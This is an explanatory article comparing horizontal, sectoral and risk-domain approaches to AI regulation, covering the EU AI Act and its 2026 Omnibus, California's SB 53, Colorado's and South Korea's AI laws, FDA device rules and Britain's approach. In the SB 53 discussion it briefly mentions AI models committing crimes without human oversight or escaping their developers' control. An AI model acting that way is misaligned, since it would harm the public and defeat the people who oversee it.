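# Horizontal versus sectoral regulation of AI: when to use general rules and when to regulate by risk domain

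## What horizontal, sectoral and risk-domain rules are

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and government policies on how people build, sell and use AI systems. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Some of the bills deal with faked videos, some with biased software in hiring or lending, and some with AI systems that might escape their makers' control. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", but these problems have little in common, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

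A law on AI could cover AI wherever people use it, AI in a single industry, or a single danger that AI might make worse. Much of the argument about AI policy is about which of these a law should cover, and people on different sides often use the same words for different things.

### Technology, industry, danger

A horizontal rule applies to AI across all sectors and uses. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example. A sectoral rule, which many writers call vertical, applies to AI in one industry or one application. Examples include a law that makes a manufacturer prove its diagnostic software safe before selling it to hospitals, and a law on hiring software. A risk-domain rule applies to one kind of danger in whatever sector it arises, often chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and their misuse.

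Horizontal rules apply according to the technology, sectoral rules according to the industry, and risk-domain rules according to the danger. Because these criteria differ in kind, the three categories don't form a scale from broad to narrow, and a single statute can belong to more than one.

Most of the literature uses only two of these categories. In a 2023 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan call an approach horizontal when regulators write one comprehensive regulation to cover AI's many effects, and vertical when they write separate regulations for different applications or types of AI. In their account, the EU leans horizontal and China leans vertical, but both mix the two approaches. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan doubt that either approach could work alone, because a single law cannot set meaningful requirements for every application, and many unconnected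 rules are expensive to comply with.

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, makes nearly the same distinction and examines the assumptions behind each approach. A horizontal approach assumes that AI systems share certain causes of harm, so one set of duties makes sense for all of them. EU officials named five such causes when they prepared the AI Act: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, unpredictability as systems keep adapting, and dependence on data. The other approach, which Park calls context-specific and prefers, assumes that harm from AI mostly resembles the harm that already occurred in each field before AI. On that view, it is better to adapt the existing law of medicine, credit or transport than to pass a new statute covering all of them.

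Park also lists other names for this pair. Israeli policy documents use "lateral" and "modular". Legal scholars use "bundled" and "unbundled", "omnibus" and "sectoral", and, from telecommunications law, "horizontal layered" and "vertical silo". These terms are not exact synonyms. The term "context-specific" comes from the British government, which said it would regulate the outcomes AI is likely to produce in particular applications rather than assign rules to entire sectors. A hospital's triage software and its payroll software belong to one sector, but under the British approach they would be two contexts.

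A rule about one danger fits badly into either two-part scheme. A law on AI help with biological weapons looks vertical because it is narrow, but horizontal because it applies to chatbots, laboratory assistants and coding tools alike. Curl and Rozenshtein avoid this problem by sorting laws by the harm they address, and treating the actor and the law's design separately. They point to two statutes that the media described as landmark AI legislation: Colorado's AI Act of 2024, on bias in automated decisions, and California's SB 53 of 2025, on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. A legislator who lumped the two together might conclude that one omnibus bill is enough, when the state probably needs several bills.

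### Two meanings of "horizontal"

O'Shaughnessy, Sheehan and Park all use "horizontal" for a comprehensive law that adds duties, but the word applies equally to a government policy that removes duties across every sector.

Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, directed the heads of all US agencies to identify regulations and policies that may inhibit AI innovation and to begin repealing or changing them, according to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave all agencies a similar instruction. It also had the White House science office ask the public which federal rules were hindering AI, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The office's request sorted possible barriers into five categories, listed in the International Center for Law & Economics' reply: regulatory mismatch, structural incompatibility, lack of regulatory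 clarity, direct hindrance and organizational factors. None of these categories is specific to an industry, so a rule about hospitals and a rule about lorries could both count as a regulatory mismatch.

Two people who both favour a "horizontal approach" may therefore want opposite things, one a European-style statute and the other a broad repeal of old rules. Broad deregulation can also coexist with strict regulation. For example, agencies could repeal outdated requirements in finance and transport in the same year that Congress restricts the help a model may give with nerve agents.

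Preemption, in which federal law displaces US state law, can also remove duties from many sectors at once. No attempt so far has had the force of a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against its AI Act, Colorado replaced the Act's original duties with lighter ones based on notices.

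The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than any of the executive moves. It would bar new obligations on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting) but would not affect generally applicable law or rules for businesses that deploy AI. One of its two sponsors now wants "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and keep those that are more protective. Congress can therefore decide how much state law to displace separately from how many duties to create.

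### What brings someone under a rule

After legislators choose which technology, industry or danger to regulate, they still need a regulatory trigger, the fact that brings a particular person or company under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish three kinds of trigger, based on the use, the model or the company.

Their example of a use trigger is HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It would have applied whenever an AI system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and health care. Developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The reach of such a trigger depends heavily on its wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill's definition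 of "decision" as so loose that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have owed the state an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047, a California bill that failed to become law in 2024, as their example of a trigger based on the model. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a later amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. Their sample clause for a trigger based on the company covers any developer that spent over $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The clause applies regardless of which models the company trains or who uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour the company trigger, partly because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their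 products.

Triggers other than use became attractive when general-purpose models arrived. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the AI Act's definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model has no single use that could trigger a rule. The AI Act had to change for this reason, because its first drafts covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that legislators added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared. The final law has a use trigger in one part and a model trigger in another.

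To single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, lawmakers mostly count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Three thresholds matter:

- 10^23 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines this is one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, next to the ability to generate language, images or video, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A model below the line can still qualify.
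- 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model above this line poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission puts the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions and says that a handful of companies make these models.
- 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 starts here, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

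The 10^26 threshold is a stand-in for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research finding identifies it as the point where catastrophic potential begins. Its appeal is mostly practical, since developers can work out in advance whether the law will apply to them. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, and reviewers must consider this advance certainty among other factors.

### Before the harm or after it

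An ex ante, or preventive, rule imposes duties before any harm occurs, while an ex post, or responsive, rule imposes liability or penalties afterwards. Curl and Rozenshtein class licences, tests before release and restrictions on a model's capabilities as preventive. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes a responsive duty on online platforms, which must remove fake intimate images once someone reports them. Liability for damages is partly responsive and partly preventive, because a court compensates the victim after the injury, but the prospect of paying makes companies careful beforehand.

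Preventive (ex ante) rules are easiest to justify where harm is fast or irreversible. Damages can compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased program, but they can't undo an epidemic. However, preventive rules require legislators to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many applications, and if they predict badly, the rule will be too broad. Developers pay to comply with ex ante rules and usually pass the cost to customers, whereas under ex post rules the victim bears the loss first and must then seek a remedy, which is often slow and expensive.

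Coverage, trigger and timing are independent choices, and existing rules and proposals combine them in quite different ways.

| Rule | What it covers | Trigger | Timing | Who carries the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk part | Many sectors | Use | Mainly before harm | Makers and deployers of systems for the listed uses |
| Medical-device approval | One industry | Use | Mainly before harm | Device makers |
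| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | One danger, any sector | Use | After harm | Online platforms |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers, any sector | Model and company | Mainly before harm, with incident reports after | In full, about five to eight companies |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Any sector | Company | Left open | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year |

SB 53 applies whether a model is used in a bank, a school or a video game, but its full duties fall only on developers that have trained a model above the 10^26-operation threshold and that had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies meet both conditions. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, mainly to issue a basic report with each new model and to report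 serious incidents. New York and Illinois have enacted similar frontier laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### One model, three uses

Suppose a large developer has trained a general-purpose model that exceeds all of these compute thresholds. A medical supplier builds the model into a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A software firm builds it into a CV screener that it sells to employers. A private person with a chat subscription asks the model for help with a dangerous pathogen.

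A comprehensive law modelled on the AI Act treats both medical devices and employment as high-risk areas, so the supplier of a hospital triage tool and the firm that makes a CV screener must meet the same requirements. Park lists these as a conformity assessment, risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, and standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The hospital and the employer, as deployers, have different obligations. Park objects to the uniform requirements for suppliers. The triage tool mainly threatens patients' safety and the CV screener mainly threatens fairness, and a legislature could deal with each separately at less cost.

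The high-risk list does not cover the pathogen question. No firm has sold a product for that purpose, and the person asking is neither a provider nor a business deploying a system. In the draft Act that O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan described, an ordinary chatbot faced only transparency requirements. Legislators later added a section on models, which partly closes this gap by giving the developer duties concerning systemic risk. Without such a section, a comprehensive law would regulate the triage tool and the CV screener in detail but would not cover the use that could kill the most people.

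Sectoral rules divide oversight among agencies. The medical-device regulator checks whether the triage tool ranks patients correctly, and the supplier has to satisfy it before selling. The employer is responsible under discrimination law for how it rejects applicants, and Illinois has a statute aimed specifically at discriminatory AI in hiring. Officials who know the field can ask better questions, such as whether the triage tool misses strokes or the hiring tool rejects women, provided they have the staff and technical knowledge. But no industry regulator oversees a chat about building a biological weapon. Building one is a crime with or without AI, so the police can pursue the person who tries it, but the developer owes no duty under either set of sectoral rules. There is also a smaller gap in the hospital. If nurses ask an ordinary chatbot to rank their patients, nobody has sold a triage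 tool, so a device rule that depends on a product's intended purpose may not apply.

A risk-domain rule moves the burden to the developer, which can test the model before release and watch for misuse afterwards. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a fairly light version. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. It must summarise the results when it deploys the model. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute does not require the model to refuse the question about the pathogen, though a stricter rule of the same kind could.

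This rule requires nothing of the hospital, the supplier, the software firm or the employer. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. That definition excludes a triage tool that misjudges patients one at a time and a CV screener that turns away thousands of qualified people.

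The rule also has gaps within its own domain. It does not cover information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, or any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however much information about pathogens that model can provide. In the findings at the start of AGORA's text, California's legislators concede that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

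## The case for one comprehensive AI law

A legislature can keep passing narrow laws to close the gaps it knows about, or it can pass one law for AI as a whole. The argument for a single law has four premises: AI harms in different fields have common causes, sectoral law leaves gaps, one set of definitions costs less than many, and a central body can build expertise that small regulators can't afford. Several critics of the EU's AI Act accept some of these premises but reject the conclusion.

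### The four premises

AI systems in different sectors share some causes of failure. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer builds a system that finds statistical correlations in training data, and the resulting program may run millions or billions of computations to turn an input into an output. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* traces two problems to this method: developers often can't predict what the system will produce, and they often can't explain the output afterwards. Both problems affect programs that read X-rays and programs that read CVs. Bias also arises in much the same way in both, since a system trained on skewed records tends to reproduce the skew. In either field, developers can test only some of the situations in which customers will use the product. Supporters of a general law conclude that the same basic precautions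 should apply across sectors: representative data, records of what the system did, accuracy tests, and a person who can intervene.

But problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. An explanation of a diagnosis may help a doctor decide whether to trust it, while a self-driving car has to brake before anyone could read an explanation. Tolerable error rates differ just as much. The premise therefore supports common procedures, such as keeping documentation, better than it supports common performance standards. Herbosch takes a similar position. He treats opacity and unpredictability as real problems for liability and discrimination law, but rejects a sweeping statute and prefers to add a few procedural safeguards to existing law.

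Discrimination is the clearest example of a gap in sectoral law. European law prohibited discriminatory hiring long before the AI Act, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved. Even one who does can't see how the program weighed the application, and so can't gather the facts needed to start a case. EU officials gave this as a reason for new legislation. Existing law can still help. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal barred a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score applicants, but other lenders can't learn from such a ruling how to test their own software.

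Sectoral rules can also leave gaps in the supply chain. A banking supervisor can question a bank, but it may have no authority over the company that built the bank's model. A general law can place duties on every company in the chain. Under the AI Act, a firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal duties of the provider, the company responsible for putting the system on the market. The original supplier must then give that firm documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

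A single comprehensive law can define AI once for every sector. If six statutes each define it differently, a company that sells the same document-reading software to banks, clinics and schools has to work out six times whether the law applies. With one statute, it can reuse most of its compliance work. The EU had another reason to want a single definition: its member states might otherwise have passed 27 national laws and split the common market.

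The officials who compared options for the AI Act in 2021 expected separate sectoral rules to have low total costs because they would cover few uses. They also thought tailored rules would probably limit risk better than a general law in the uses they did cover. But they rejected the sectoral option because it would leave other uses unprotected, might take a very long time, and could produce contradictory requirements. They also rejected applying the full set of duties to all AI, which they judged not worth the cost. The official case for the AI Act therefore rested on coverage and consistency, and did not depend on general rules being the best ones for any particular use.

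**Central expertise.** A national agency for lifts or toys is unlikely to hire many machine-learning specialists. The same officials estimated that supervision would take between one and 25 full-time staff in each country and about ten at EU level, and expected pooling to save effort overall. Some of this expertise carries over between industries. The private bodies that certify AI products in the EU now apply for authorisation under two kinds of code, one for the product and one for the technology, with separate technology codes for text, structured data, and images and video. An inspector who can test image recognition in a lift can apply much of that skill to a medical scanner, but the team also needs someone who knows medicine.

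### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act has four main sets of rules, and most AI systems fall under none of them.

The EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, though many of the bans have exceptions. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act for lawyers, gives as examples scraping facial images to build recognition databases and police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places.

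*High-risk rules* apply to AI systems defined in two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. Providers in both groups must meet the same requirements, from risk management to human oversight, before they sell their systems. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance.

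*Transparency duties* are lighter. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it.

The chapter on general-purpose models applies to developers regardless of how their customers use the models. All developers must provide documentation and a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

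The EU AI Act, the best-known horizontal AI law, uses a list of sectors to determine which AI systems face its heaviest duties, and it puts the most dangerous models in a separate tier. Its drafters therefore still had to decide which industries and dangers matter most. Belgium raised a related concern in its comments to the Council of the European Union on the 2021 draft. It accepted that a horizontal approach has advantages but noted that people can repurpose AI systems for uses that have their own particular features.

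The EU AI Act applies one definition of AI, one set of requirements and one set of penalties across sectors, and it centralizes part of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has also had exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. National authorities keep control of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts, where knowledge of the sector matters most.

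### Regulating the same product twice

The most concrete objection to the AI Act comes from industries that already needed approval to sell their products. For example, EU medical-device law already requires a company whose software looks for tumours in scans to manage risks, evaluate the software clinically, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Most software of this kind must also satisfy a notified body, a government-authorised inspection organisation. The AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation and a quality management system again, and adds duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The company may face two sets of standards, and two interpretations of "risk", for one product.

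The Act's defenders reply that the two laws deal with different problems. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as dangers specific to AI. Device law was not written with all of these in mind. The company may also add the AI checks to its existing risk and quality systems, and one conformity assessment covers both laws, so in principle it faces a single inspection with a longer checklist. This is a fair answer to the charge of pure duplication, but it holds only if enough notified bodies understand both medicine and machine learning. Legislators evidently doubted that there would be enough, since they let existing product inspectors assess AI requirements, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 2026 while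 those inspectors apply for a separate AI designation.

How much of the AI Act applies directly to a product maker depends on which section of Annex I covers its industry. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), Section A contains laws based on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety. Under this framework, manufacturers often show compliance by following agreed technical standards. Section A covers medical devices, toys and lifts. Section B contains other product laws, such as those on aviation, cars and railways.

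The AI Act is horizontal for Section A products, such as lifts, because its requirements apply to them directly, alongside the product law. For Section B products, such as aeroplanes, regulation remains largely sectoral. Almost none of the Act applies to them directly. EU institutions are supposed to write equivalent requirements into each industry's own law over time, and the industry's usual regulator then enforces them.

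Machinery was originally listed in Section A, so a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes close would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Commission had planned guidelines on how the two laws fit together. Legislators went further in the Omnibus and moved machinery to Section B, citing possible overlaps, the specific nature of the sector and the need for simpler rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the change as giving priority to a sector-specific approach.

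After the move, a robot maker will probably do much of the same work, but under one law. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

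Medical devices stayed in Section A. The Commission had suggested moving them too, in a separate December 2025 proposal to revise device law, but the Omnibus gives them a different kind of relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, and how far that requirement can be relaxed without reducing overall protection. The decision to move machinery but not medical devices looks more like the result of bargaining than of a consistent principle. Overlap with existing law would justify moving medical devices at least as much, since their makers must already supply clinical evidence.

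The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Moved it from Section A to Section B | AI requirements in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices and other Section A products | Left them there, with relief for overlaps to follow | 2 August 2028, a year later than planned |
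| High-risk uses in Annex III | Left the list alone and postponed the duties | 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| Prohibited practices | Added AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Additions since 2 December 2026, earlier bans since February 2025 |
| Marking of synthetic content | Gave systems already on the market four more months | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for those older systems |
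| General-purpose models | Left the 10^25 threshold alone | Since August 2025 |

Two less visible changes also reduce what the Act covers. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The postponement also exempts more systems, because high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

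### Are fixed lists risk-based?

The EU describes the AI Act as risk-based, meaning that the rules become stricter as the danger grows. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that important parts of it don't work that way. Ebers is a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu. The technology trade association CCIA Europe supported the paper, which he describes as independent research.

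He mainly objects that the Act assigns systems to categories in advance instead of assessing risk case by case. A crude tool that sorts a handful of applications and a program that screens millions of people may both fall under "employment", while a dangerous use that nobody listed falls outside the categories. He adds that legislators chose the categories with little empirical evidence and that the Act weighs risks but not benefits. In his view, the tier for general-purpose models also contradicts the risk-based approach, and the horizontal design creates double burdens. He concludes that the Act regulates some areas too much and others too little.

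Defenders have a fairly good answer to the point about categories. A list tells companies before they invest whether the law will apply, whereas a case-by-case test would leave them waiting for a regulator's or a court's opinion. The list is also flexible. The European Commission can amend Annex III as evidence comes in, and a provider can show that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Some uncertainty remains, though. In its draft guidelines on Annex I, the Commission concedes that it can't list every product-related system that might count as high-risk.

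The failure to weigh benefits is a harder problem. EU officials discussed a recruitment program that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to prevent discrimination against women. They concluded that the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business. That reasoning is coherent when a right conflicts with a profit, but it works less well in medicine, where lives are at stake on both sides. If a triage tool misses some strokes but fewer than overworked nurses do, a requirement that keeps it out of hospitals for a year could cause deaths. A regulator that looks only at the tool's own errors won't notice them.

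Ebers wants to keep the Act. He thinks guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's power to adopt detailed rules can bring it closer to a real assessment of risk, with sector-specific laws to complement it. The Omnibus follows part of this advice by narrowing the definition of safety components and setting out a procedure for overlaps, but it does not add a general test comparing a system's benefits with its risks.

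Some of the Act's rigidity is specific to the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the Act an excellent starting point for a holistic approach but noted that EU constitutional and internal-market law constrained it. The EU's main power in this area is to harmonise the rules for its common market, so its lawyers used the product-safety template they already had. That template suits physical products such as lifts better than decisions about welfare benefits. A country with wider legislative powers could write a comprehensive law without treating every AI system as a product.

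### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it applies across the economy and imposes heavier duties in certain areas, including health care, energy, hiring, loans and transport. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in these areas must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documentation. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are using it and label the output. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, have additional safety duties.

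The Korean law is much lighter, however. It has no list of banned practices, and a large part of it promotes the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. The Act also addresses double regulation from the outset by treating a company as compliant if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, as specified by decree. The EU is only now working out a comparable rule for medical devices. Even with a single AI statute, Korea has several agencies enforcing its digital laws, and they have a history of both cooperation and conflict over their responsibilities.

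Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered many sectors but only one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination. It applied to AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, notify the people concerned, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. Some critics think such laws cover much more than their lists suggest, because so much ordinary software influences decisions.

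These duties never took effect. Colorado first postponed them from February to June 2026, then replaced them in May 2026 with the lighter, notice-based law. A person who loses a job opportunity because of an algorithm will have some right to information, but companies will not face the general duty of care that was the core of the original Act.

### Design, timing or politics

The EU attributes its retreat mostly to delays. The legislators wrote that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. This is plausible, because the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and without a standard each company has to guess what that means for its product.

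But the law's broad design may have contributed to the delay in the standards. It is difficult to write one standard for accuracy or human oversight that makes sense for toys, credit scores and border checks. How much of the delay this explains is unclear, since standards for a single industry can also run late. The transfer of machinery is better evidence of a design problem, because legislators accepted that a sector with its own safety law should receive its AI requirements through that law.

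Colorado's experience points more towards politics. Its Act dealt with a single harm and did not depend on unfinished European-style standards, yet it lost more of its substance than the EU's did. It also faced lawsuits and a federal task force set up to oppose state AI laws, which the EU did not face. South Korea's law, which covers more kinds of harm than Colorado's, took effect on schedule with small fines and a long grace period. Judging by these cases, a law's survival depends more on how heavy its duties are and how strong the opposition is than on how many sectors it covers. But three laws from such different political systems can't settle the question.

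The European retreat seems to expose a fairly specific fault, that of imposing a full set of product duties on industries that already require approval before sale. In hiring and credit, which have no comparable approval system, the Omnibus postponed the duties without shortening the list. It also left the model threshold unchanged and extended the bans. The high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, so nobody can say whether they prevent harm.

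The Commission's rules on overlaps, due in August 2027, will test the design better than the postponements have. If medical-device law matches only some of the AI Act's requirements, the EU can drop the duplicates for those devices and still apply the rest of the Act. If it matches nearly all of them, there will be little reason to keep medical devices in Section A of Annex I.

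## The case for sectoral regulators and existing law

Supporters of sectoral regulation would treat most of the economy the way the EU now treats machinery. Each industry's regulator would stay in charge and add AI requirements to that industry's rules where existing ones fall short, and the legislature would pass no general AI statute.

Supporters of sectoral regulation argue that tolerable error rates differ from one use of AI to the next, and that the officials who know how much harm an error does in a particular field mostly work for its regulator already. Existing law also covers many of the harms. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software is involved, and so does a fraudster who clones a voice to steal someone's savings. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes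 how regulators applied sector-specific rules to automated decisions about jobs, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT.

Narrow rules are also easier to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment analysis points out that a regulator can try a remedy on one kind of harm without making it fit every other use of AI, and legislators can copy it elsewhere if it works.

### How the FDA regulates AI devices

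The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical devices that use AI since 1995, under a statute that covers devices in general. Its authority depends on what the software is for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded from that authority hospital administration software, wellness apps unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and some software that advises doctors. The last exclusion applies only if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

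Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans. Most AI devices so far count as moderate risk (Class II), and their makers usually file a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market by comparing their intended use, technological characteristics and performance in tests. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can ask the FDA to classify the product as a new type. A high-risk (Class III) device needs full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96% of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's list had come through the 510(k) route.

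The company's duties continue after the sale. Makers of devices in every class must report adverse events and run a quality management system. If the software can connect to the internet, the company will usually also need a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

Device law is designed for products that stay much the same once they are on sale, but software companies want to retrain their models as new data come in. A significant change would normally require another submission. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised the predetermined change control plan, which a company files with its original application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined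 Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the agency's current, non-binding advice for AI software.

The maker of the brain-scan software might plan to retrain it every year on images from newer scanners, test each version on the same reserved set of scans, and release only versions that miss no more bleeds than the last one. The maker could then release those updates without a new submission, provided the device remained safe and effective. Training the software to detect tumours as well would fall outside such a plan.

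This is probably the best example of a sector regulator solving a problem specific to AI. But the FDA could not do it just by reinterpreting the old statute. It proposed the idea in 2019 and got express authority three years later. Relying on existing law in this field has also meant amending it, and regulators would have worse tools if the legislature never updated the law.

The FDA listed 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the previous annual count, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number may be higher because, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

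Regulators can authorise an AI medical device without evidence that it benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published research for every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would miss tests that companies ran privately, and software that measures a heart chamber may not need a mortality trial. Still, the 510(k) route clears devices based on their resemblance to older ones, so a long chain of resemblances can bring a product to market without anyone checking whether patients do better. This seems to be a fault of device law more than of sectoral regulation as such, and a general AI law requiring accuracy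 and documentation would not obviously correct it.

The FDA has hired ECRI, an independent non-profit that studies medical care, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to a report from Taiwan, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test some devices in its laboratory, and a public dashboard will help regulators, makers and hospitals spot faults early. Whether the FDA needs new powers for such monitoring is still disputed, and Congress has ordered the agency to report on the question.

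### Britain's principles without a statute

Britain tried to apply the sectoral idea to the whole economy. In a March 2023 white paper, the government gave existing regulators five principles to interpret in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. A financial regulator and a medicines regulator could give "fairness" different meanings, and ministers thought they should. The government did not create an AI regulator or legally require existing regulators to follow the principles, though it expected to add a legal duty later.

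By the end of July 2026, Britain had no cross-sector AI statute. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted 16 British instruments that deal with general-purpose AI. Twelve are guidance or similar documents, two are strategies, and two are binding statutes. The statutes are the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and neither puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

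Britain's competition authority has studied foundation models, and in 2026 financial authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI and resilience to cyberattacks. The government set up the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. But the institute has no statutory mandate. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot order them to change anything. The government has kept the 2023 design for more than three years without enacting the legal duty that ministers had planned to support it.

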